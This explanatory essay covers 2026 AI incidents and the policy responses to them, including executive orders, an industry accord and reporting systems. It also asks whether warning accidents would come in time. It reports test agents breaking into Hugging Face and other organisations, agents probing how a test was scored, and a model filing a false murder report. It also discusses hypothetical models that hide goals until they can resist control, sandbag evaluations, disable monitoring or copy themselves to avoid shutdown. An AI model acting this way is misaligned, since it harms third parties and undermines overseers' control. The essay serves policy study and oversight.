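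Even an unpopular lobby can be effective, because it only has to stop a bill at one stage, while supporters have to get it through the House, the Senate and the president. The clearest known success for industry pressure is the shortened review period in the June executive order. Other successes may go unnoticed, because there is no record of a bill that legislators were too afraid to introduce. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of working on AI safety at all. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money from now on.

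### Whether companies profit from alarm

Some people suspect that AI companies encourage public fear because it helps their business. Investors can take a warning that a model could threaten humanity as a sign that the model is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read the essay. Public fear can also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow more easily than small ones. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

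Alberto himself thinks Amodei is mostly honest. He points out that Amodei called for safety rules long before he could impose any, and that someone can want to make money and still care about other things. The companies also don't all want the same thing, since Brockman and Amodei funded opposing sides in the midterms. If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they aren't working very well. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

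Executives' motives are also poor evidence of whether the danger is real. Hugging Face had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models when it reported the attack, and an employee who resigns in protest gives up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world. A company's sincerity is easier to judge from what it gives up. By that measure, Anthropic's record is mixed, since it postponed training its next model but promoted the industry's weaker draft bill in October.

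## What governments and companies did after the AI incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the claim that regulation follows accidents. In April, Anthropic held back a model because it was too good at hacking, and over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations. Governments and companies responded within weeks or months each time. A response supports the claim if it is binding and would not have happened without the incident.

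### Claude Mythos Preview and the June executive order

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in software, including the systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners, and announced 150 more on 2 June (Fortune, 2026). The same day, at most nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model, President Trump signed an executive order on testing such models. Concern about Mythos prompted the order, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. No one had reported an attack by Mythos, so the government was responding to a demonstrated capability, not an accident.

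Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* describes the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach, although CAISI had already signed testing agreements with three more developers in May. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to give the order its title, set up a review that works like this:

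1. Within 60 days, several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer works with the government to find out whether its next model is over that line.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Selected partners can also get early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
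4. Government and industry share the software weaknesses they find through a clearinghouse and work on repairs.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order bars using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. Its opening section attributes American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order still matters for developers because it creates lasting arrangements, including secret benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. A developer that doesn't take part may find it harder to sell to cautious customers or stay on good terms with officials. If ARI is right that the administration has been holding back models on unspecified criteria, developers have even more reason to volunteer.

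The order closely matches the Mythos case, since it covers hacking ability and models that a company is about to release. It does not cover an unreleased model that causes trouble inside a company's own tests, which is what happened in the next incident.

### How 90 days became 30

The government review in the May draft of the executive order was weaker than some officials had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some of them had earlier publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The FDA can keep a drug off the market, but the draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, made the review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days for it.

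Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing Semafor, says Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks each called Trump between the night of 20 May and the next morning. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to start, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Sacks had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, and according to Hürriyet Daily News, staff there had believed he supported the order.

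The draft set a limit of 90 days, and industry executives wanted about 14. The final limit was 30 days, almost four-fifths of the way from the draft to the executives' figure.

The shorter review is the only change we can confidently attribute to the calls. An Axios source quoted by Tech Times also credits Sacks with the voluntary approach and the ban on licensing, but Tech Policy Press found both in the May draft, so he either won them earlier or gets too much credit.

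The companies were also divided. Tech Times reports that OpenAI had broadly supported the original order, which put it at odds with Musk and Zuckerberg. After the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic and Google also praised it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it too but said the government needed the power to block dangerous systems.

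### The break-ins of the summer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR found in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. These agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

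On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. There was a fourth case in September, and there were smaller but stranger incidents in the autumn. One Anthropic model reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police, and according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, the company waited more than two months to tell the police. Another Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

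Unlike Mythos in April, these incidents did harm, but nobody is known to have died and the main victims were organisations. The government knew about Mythos because Anthropic announced it. Months could pass between a break-in and its disclosure, so an accident that stayed secret until July could not have led to an order signed in June.

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). This was less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but a meeting at about that time was likely even without the break-in. The White House had given its agencies 60 days from 2 June to prepare the classified tests, and that period ended on 1 August.

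### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This reversed the position it took in 2025, when it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

Most of the reversal came before the Hugging Face break-in, which had become public eight weeks earlier, so the break-in does not explain most of it. OpenAI published its blueprint for compulsory testing in the first week of June, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders. The blueprint still left the final decision on a release to the developer, so OpenAI had not dropped its objection to requiring government approval.

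The break-in may have made OpenAI more insistent, and it made a purely voluntary position harder to defend because the company's own precautions had just failed. But OpenAI's stated case for federal rules changed little. It had already argued in June that democratic institutions should make these choices and that the federal government has resources no company can copy, such as classified intelligence and secure computers.

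OpenAI also paused some of its own training in September. The pause is better evidence of how seriously the company took the incidents than a request for a law that Congress was unlikely to pass soon.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown and five weeks before the midterm elections. The signatories promised four layers of checks:

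1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the monitoring too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord's wording. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done. Unlike the June order, the accord also covers models still in training.

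Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties or certification and gives no federal agency a role in checking compliance. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that there is no common auditor or agreed method of testing. Until the companies agree on standards among themselves, each can therefore decide what its chosen auditor examines.

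The list of signatories also has gaps. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos among those who attended without signing. Nvidia, which did sign, is best known for making chips.

On the same day, Trump signed two executive orders, which were binding on government staff. One required them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The other was about a government website, so the only binding instruction about AI that day was the change in terminology.

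### The President's refusal to slow down

Trump resisted pressure to slow AI development after the incidents. Musk and Altman supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Trump blamed such concerns on "negative forces" and repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

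The administration chose to work with AI companies instead of regulating them partly as a matter of principle. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this preference. The administration had held it since long before the summer, and the hacking of several organisations did not change it.

The order of events also doesn't fit the simple account well. Mythos led to a government testing scheme although it had hurt nobody, while the break-ins led to a promise of "self-policing". Lawyers at Crowell & Moring observe that the White House seemed to go "in the other direction" as concern about AI grew. This may be because Mythos worried the security agencies, which already had a proposal and could carry out most of it themselves. Preventing another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have meant supervising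 how companies run their own tests, which the administration did not want to do.

Still, the incidents probably had some effect on Trump. He gathered the heads of the industry to sign a document about rogue models, which he would hardly have needed to do if he saw no problem at all. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Public pressure seems to have been strong enough to make him do something, but he could still choose something that required very little of him and the companies.

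### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who would coordinate federal policy and report to him and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose was to keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the defence department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

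The Super Intelligence Force's first clear statement was about incidents. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning came days after Anthropic admitted its delay over the false murder report and was the fastest response of the year.

A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so TRT Haber goes too far in treating the warning as the end of voluntary reporting and the start of mandatory accountability. The White House also mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules in its account of the task force's first official meeting on 15 October. Officials could still put pressure on a company that ignored them, for instance by investigating it under existing law.

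At that meeting the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about break-ins and similar problems. Clayton and the national cyber director will lead work on the accord, and the President's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, including how to keep control of models and who is accountable for them.

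The reporting system could be the most useful part, because officials can't investigate an accident they haven't heard of. But a company has to decide for itself that something has gone wrong before anyone else can ask whether it reported the problem in time. The European Commission found this weakness even with compulsory reporting, when it learned of some cases from newspapers.

### The deadlines agreed in December

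The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. Reports differ on whether the accord is binding. HeadTopics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants* (2026), an automated news summary, says that the government was making safety measures "not merely voluntary but mandated". The Semafor story that Political Wire quotes calls the accord nonbinding but adds that the meeting gave it more weight.

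The White House's statement settles the question. CNA carries Reuters' quotations from it, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes one passage at greater length. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its text agrees with Reuters' wherever the two overlap.

| Date | What the companies will do | Verb in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
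| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on their models | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

All of these are words for promises, and the promise about the board is weaker than the rest. The accord's signatories also say they will adopt the checks "regardless of whether this is required", and that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which implies that the steps are not yet law. The dates are therefore not legally binding, though missing them would be politically awkward.

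The longer quotation also shows that in December the companies only have to announce a date for introducing the technical controls, not introduce them, and that date could be years away. An auditor hired on 31 December might have to wait for some of the controls it is meant to check. None of the four dates is for an auditor's first report.

American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it never had might still face a case from the FTC. Such a case would punish a false claim about safety, however, and a company could avoid it by claiming less. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the task force is to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

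### The Dumfries House Principles

The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the King's September meeting in Scotland took place soon after Amodei called for a slowdown. The companies then held confidential talks through the Ditchley Foundation and published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. In them, the companies accept that AI may pose "potential existential risks" and that humans must always stay in control of it. They also say that developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm.

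IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), which closely follows the organisers' announcement, says that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". The principles therefore probably bind no one. A company that signs up to "proportionate" responsibility for foreseeable harm has not agreed to pay any particular victim, and a court would still have to decide what harm was foreseeable.

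LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that the launch came in the same week as the warnings about encryption. The companies had been discussing the principles since September, so the warnings can't have caused them.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants something stronger. Days before the launch, he told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in January 2027, and Burnham hopes its leaders will ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November, 16 months after the Hugging Face attack, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

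### Other explanations for the responses

| Response | Event before it | Delay | Who has to obey | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Mythos, April | At most 9 weeks | Federal agencies | Security without slowing innovation |
| OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, 9 September | Hugging Face attack, disclosed 16 July | 8 weeks | Nobody | Democratic institutions should set the rules, as OpenAI had argued in June |
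| White House accord, 29 September | The same attack, and Anthropic's disclosures | 11 weeks from the first disclosure | Nobody | Public trust in AI |
| Task force's warning, October | Anthropic's late report to the police | Days | Nobody, under any new rule | Companies must take responsibility |
| Deadlines, 3 December | The accord | 9 weeks | Nobody | To carry out the accord |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September | 12 weeks | Nobody | AI should serve human dignity |

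The timing fits the idea that incidents lead to action, but several other things were happening at once.

Many of the proposals existed before the break-ins. In the first week of June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September, had been before the legislature since 2025. The accord is harder to trace to earlier proposals, because its central promise addresses what went wrong in July. But banks and listed companies have used its approach, internal controls backed by an outside audit, for decades.

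The companies also had investors to think about. On 20 May, the day the calls to Trump began, SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, published its plans to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for its own share sale on 1 June, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. A company about to sell shares might oppose a review that could delay its products, or welcome one that reassures investors. Musk opposed the long review, while OpenAI supported it and Anthropic praised the final order. The share sales may have made all three companies care more about the rules, but they don't explain which rules each one wanted.

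Competition with China is a better explanation for why the administration scaled back its review of new models than for why it created the review. Trump gave competition as a reason for dropping the May draft, and the callers had made the same argument. But the United States was competing with China long before Mythos, and the administration created the review only afterwards.

The wish to override state laws is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the incidents. In December 2025, months before the first incident, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reports that he also told advisers to draft a national framework for Congress that would override many of those laws. Sacks said then that more than 1,000 state bills were pending and that the country needed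 one federal standard. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would temporarily override some state laws and that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state rules.

Companies with this motive would ask for a federal law whether or not there was an accident, and OpenAI did ask for one in June. The motive doesn't explain why companies signed the accord, which overrides no state laws. The accord could still help them argue that states don't need to act, but there is no direct evidence that they signed it for this reason.

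The incidents probably determined the subjects of the new documents. The June order is about hacking because Mythos could hack, and the accord is about models that misbehave in training and testing because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done so. How binding the documents were depended much more on what the President and the companies already wanted than on the incidents.

### What changed in law by December 2026

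Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The June order legally binds the agencies that have to run the tests, but a president can cancel an executive order at any time. On his first day back in office, Trump canceled Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had *required* companies to share safety test results with the government. The response to Mythos therefore restored less of the federal government's power to make demands of developers than Trump had removed.

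California's two new laws are real changes, but their sponsors were working on them before the incidents. The most forceful reactions to the break-ins used existing powers. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act. Legislators had set the Act's enforcement date, 2 August 2026, two years earlier. In the United States, the FTC is investigating leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony, and connects the tougher enforcement to the Hugging Face attack. But Axios reported in September that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted the investigation, though the attack may have widened it.

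Everything else was a promise: the accord, its deadlines, the Dumfries House Principles and OpenAI's support for a law. Some may become rules, as the accord's signatories suggest. Little time had also passed compared with the historical cases. Congress took eight months to act after the elixir deaths and 17 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and fewer than five months had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

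## Whether a warning accident would come in time for advanced AI

The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill came 17 months later, and it still fitted the problem because oil tankers had hardly changed. AI models change a great deal in 17 months, so people who expect an accident to bring good AI rules are assuming that it will happen early enough and that governments will respond.

This hope usually rests on warning shots, which are AI incidents that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act. The argument has three premises:

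1. Smaller failures will come before a catastrophe.
2. People will recognise them as warnings.
3. There will be time to act on them.

History gives the argument some support. Wilkinson et al. (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock*, write that lasting international rules more often follow a systemic failure than foresight. Their examples include Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. But the world survived each of these failures and could write rules afterwards, so the examples leave out any technology whose first serious failure would make that impossible.

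### Whether small failures come first

Engineers can learn from the failures of rockets and aircraft. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Apollo 1, a spacecraft that caught fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, killing its three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to its probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't investigate failures this way, because a model's behaviour comes from training and nobody designs it part by part. When a model misbehaves, its developer trains it further until the behaviour becomes rare.

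The most dangerous systems might also never fail on a small scale. Suppose a model has a goal that its developer would reject, and it can tell that the developer would retrain it if the goal became known. While the model is too weak to resist successfully, behaving well is the best way to protect its goal. That changes only once the model is strong enough to win. The developer could learn almost nothing from its good record up to then about what it would do next.

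titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, expects the opposite. The title refers to a video-game player who charges in early and ruins his team's plan. titotal thinks that even highly intelligent systems will be foolish in some ways, so some of them will attack before they can win and frighten people into cooperating. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* likewise finds the old assumption of no useful warnings weaker than it was, partly because models' abilities have turned out to be so uneven. A model might be able to break into a network but be bad at judging whether it will get caught.

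A warning accident is more likely if there are many independent chances for one. Suppose 20 models would each eventually resist control, and each has a 10% chance of trying too early to succeed. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of at least one early failure is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they all judge the situation in the same way, they will all try too early or all wait, and the chance is 10%. A few companies build the leading models with similar methods, so the true figure is probably in between.

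The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can do real but limited harm long before they can cause a catastrophe. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have been hiding a goal until they became stronger, so we can't infer from their failure whether a model that was hiding one would also slip up early.

### Whether people would recognise a warning

OpenAI publicly called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that this label is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Because the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats, many people found them funny and treated them as a bug. A near miss does little harm by definition, so anyone who doubts the danger can take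 it as reassurance.

What people believed beforehand therefore makes a large difference. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a forecasting study in which sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. If evaluators found a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics would raise that to 1%. They would be treating the discovery as multiplying the odds by about ten:

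*new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence*

An official who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and gave the discovery the same weight would end up at odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. This official would now think a catastrophe more likely than not, while the first would still think it very unlikely, even though they agreed about the strength of the evidence.

People may also disagree about whether AI caused the harm. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay from mid-2026, considers a pandemic started with AI's help. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, even though it caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Even if scientists traced a new virus to a laboratory, the virus itself might not show that a model had helped design it. The developer might have deleted the conversations, and a careful attacker would have spread the work over several accounts and models.

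Investigators could also mistake misuse for an accident. If a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank and then erases the instructions, the bank's records might look as if the agent had escaped from a test. The remedies differ because better containment does not stop a criminal with legitimate access. The opposite mistake would be just as bad. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine developers responding to an AI-assisted bioweapon by saying that the wrong people had the technology and they themselves must hurry to build a defence.

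Investigators can struggle to establish what happened even when companies cooperate. Redwood Research and METR used AI agents to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. MINT Research reports that the agents repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

Repeated incidents can also come to seem normal. Gwern compares this to industrial disasters, where the report afterwards nearly always lists earlier faults that people learned to ignore because nothing bad followed at once. Even a serious incident may not stand out. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* contrasts two cyberattacks. One cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 and made little lasting impression outside the security community. The other led an American pipeline company to suspend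 operations in 2021, and people remember it because they had to queue for petrol. Similarly, an AI's escape attempt might horrify researchers but make little impression on the public if it didn't disrupt daily life.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that warning shots persuade only people who are already prepared. In her view, people must already know what evidence would confirm the danger, recognise it quickly when it appears, and see from it something they should do. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of the rest are arguing about end-of-life care.

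Elmore says she had long believed that a machine able to converse would mean much more powerful AI was close, so when she saw ChatGPT, she left her job to campaign. She says researchers had agreed that they would want to stop if they ever caught a model deceiving its trainers, but when an Anthropic experiment found such behaviour, they argued about what it meant.

A personal story and an imagined disaster are weak evidence, but Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes supports the same conclusion, since the hazard with the larger community of experts got more attention to prevention. People can still learn the wrong lesson despite preparation, as Europe's reaction to GM crops after mad cow disease showed. If campaigners teach the public to see every AI accident as a step towards extinction, people may see even an accident caused by an ordinary software fault that way.

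### Whether there would be time

Suppose a law takes 24 months from the accident to the day it applies, and the capability of the best models doubles every four months. There would be six doublings in that time:

*growth before the law applies = 2^(24 ÷ 4) = 2⁶ = 64*

If capability means the length of task a model can complete, models that could complete one-hour tasks at the time of the accident would be able to complete 64-hour tasks when the law took effect. If a law took eight months, as it did after the elixir deaths, models would be four times as capable by then. If it took 17 months, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, they would be about 19 times as capable.

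Whether a factor of 64 makes the law too late depends on how much more capable models must become before they could cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the threshold is ten times their capability on the day of the accident, they would reach it after about 13 months, well before the law applied. If it is a hundred times, they would need nearly 27 months, and the law would arrive just in time.

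The example also leaves out a good deal:

- A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. The danger might grow slowly, or jump when the model gains one particular skill.
- Progress might slow down for lack of computing power or speed up as models do more of the research.
- Safeguards improve too. If they doubled in strength every six months, they would be 16 times as strong after two years, and capability would have outgrown them by a factor of four.
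- Companies and officials can act before a law does, as OpenAI and the White House did in 2026.
- The public may hear about the accident late. Anthropic's earliest break-ins stayed secret for most of a doubling.

Legislators can also write a law that covers models more powerful than any that exist at the time. That would be too late only if a dangerous model arrived before the law took effect.

### Whether a disaster is necessary or enough

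David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026) that people can act without a disaster. He has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He adds that job losses could also create the will to stop AI. He thinks most people do care but aren't paying attention, and that an open letter or a less harmful incident like the one at Hugging Face can get their attention.

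Krueger's main argument is that people compare AI with the wrong technologies. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a poisonous medicine before acting because their own lives weren't obviously at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, so Krueger expects them to treat it like a possible war once they understand this. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before seeing one explode. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

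The rules for recombinant DNA support Krueger's claim that nobody has to die first, but nuclear weapons support it less well. Governments that understood the bomb hurried to build it, and the superpowers never agreed on the details of disarmament. A president convinced that AI is extremely powerful might likewise decide to get it before China does. To hold back instead, politicians would have to believe that AI threatens them even if their own country builds it, and it is much harder to persuade them of that than of AI's power.

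The newsletter *The Option Space* looked at whether a warning is enough, in a study called *When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?* It covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19. The newsletter's writers picked these cases because they are well documented, fairly distinct events that often come up in debates about AI, and because the amount of cooperation that followed varied. The study found that agreement seemed likelier if five conditions were already in place:

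- an international institution with the expertise to draft a treaty
- a clear cause
- harm that crossed borders
- governments with compatible interests
- a solution ready to use

Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden within two days, experts could trace it to one reactor, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Three Mile Island caused no harm abroad and led to no treaty, but it prompted the creation of INPO, which became the model for a world association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl. Covid-19 spread worldwide and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disagreed about the cause and competed for vaccines. Their pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, and the WHO can't enforce it.

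The study is fairer than a list of successes because it includes Three Mile Island. But five conditions, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, so four cases can't show which conditions matter most. The study warns that the conditions overlap and don't amount to a predictive model. It is also about treaties, and a single country can pass a law on AI without most of these conditions. Still, several of them would probably be missing after a serious AI accident. Its cause might be disputed, the leading countries are rivals, and AI has no body with the technical and diplomatic standing that the nuclear agency had in 1986.

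### Acting before an accident

A law can set *capability triggers*, which impose a duty when a model reaches a measured level of capability, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its security once its model can break into a typical company network unaided. Josephine Schwab, who has compared climate treaties with AI policy, thinks the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave governments specific quantities to act on. She would make capability benchmarks legally binding, but notes that rapid progress makes them hard to set.

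The trigger also has to be set some margin below the dangerous level. If capability doubles every four months and evaluators test models every four months, a model just below the trigger at one test could be almost twice as capable at the next. The trigger would then have to be at most half the dangerous level, and lower still if developers needed time to comply. No margin would help if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

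Dangerous behaviour can be a trigger too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes five levels of severity for a loss of control over AI, meant to show policymakers when to step in. The move from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. Agreeing on such levels beforehand partly answers Gwern, because it is harder to dismiss an incident that meets a definition you have already accepted.

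Aviation and medicine collect reports of problems before they add up to a disaster. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) examines 11 reporting systems and recommends a similar one for AI. American pilots can report near misses to a NASA programme and receive protection from penalties such as licence suspension. Drug manufacturers must report harmful reactions to the FDA, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily.

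For AI, Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring reports of a few clearly defined, severe events and accepting voluntary reports of lesser ones. Voluntary reporting alone misses too much, but a vague duty to report everything would make the serious cases hard to find. Suppose five developers each see a model try to switch off its monitoring once a year. Each may call it a glitch, but anyone who saw all five reports would have reason to look for a common cause.

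Their proposal covers AI systems already in use, so it would have to include internal tests to catch another case like the one at Hugging Face. Engineers who reported near misses would also need protection from their employers.

*Bills drafted in advance.* Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments can use when a crisis comes. For instance, the full text of a Montreal Protocol amendment on a group of refrigerant gases was ready years before its adoption was politically possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes an example treaty with commentary. If drafting and negotiation took 16 of the 24 months in the example above, having an agreed text would cut the delay to eight months, and models would become four times as capable before the law applied instead of 64 times.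 A text that nobody has negotiated would save less time, because the negotiations would still have to take place.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital that tries out an AI system for a month can stop using it, but after five years it may have closed the department that used to do the work.

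Waiting for a warning accident means choosing to act late. People learn from the accident, but by then the technology is harder to control, and AI may also have changed.

Acting early also risks aiming rules at the wrong target. Ball pointed out that laws defining dangerous models by their size missed the first reasoning models. A wrong rule can be worse than none if it reassures people, or if companies that have paid to comply with it oppose a better one.

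Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, incident reporting is a good early rule, since a badly chosen reporting form creates some extra paperwork and officials can revise it. A permanent ban on a type of model is harder to justify on little evidence. But the same reasoning counts against letting companies build a system that nobody could switch off, because that decision would be the hardest to correct.

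Gailmard and colleagues suggest periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Reviews are safer because if attention has faded by the time a sunset clause takes effect, Congress would have to pass the rule again without a recent accident to motivate it.
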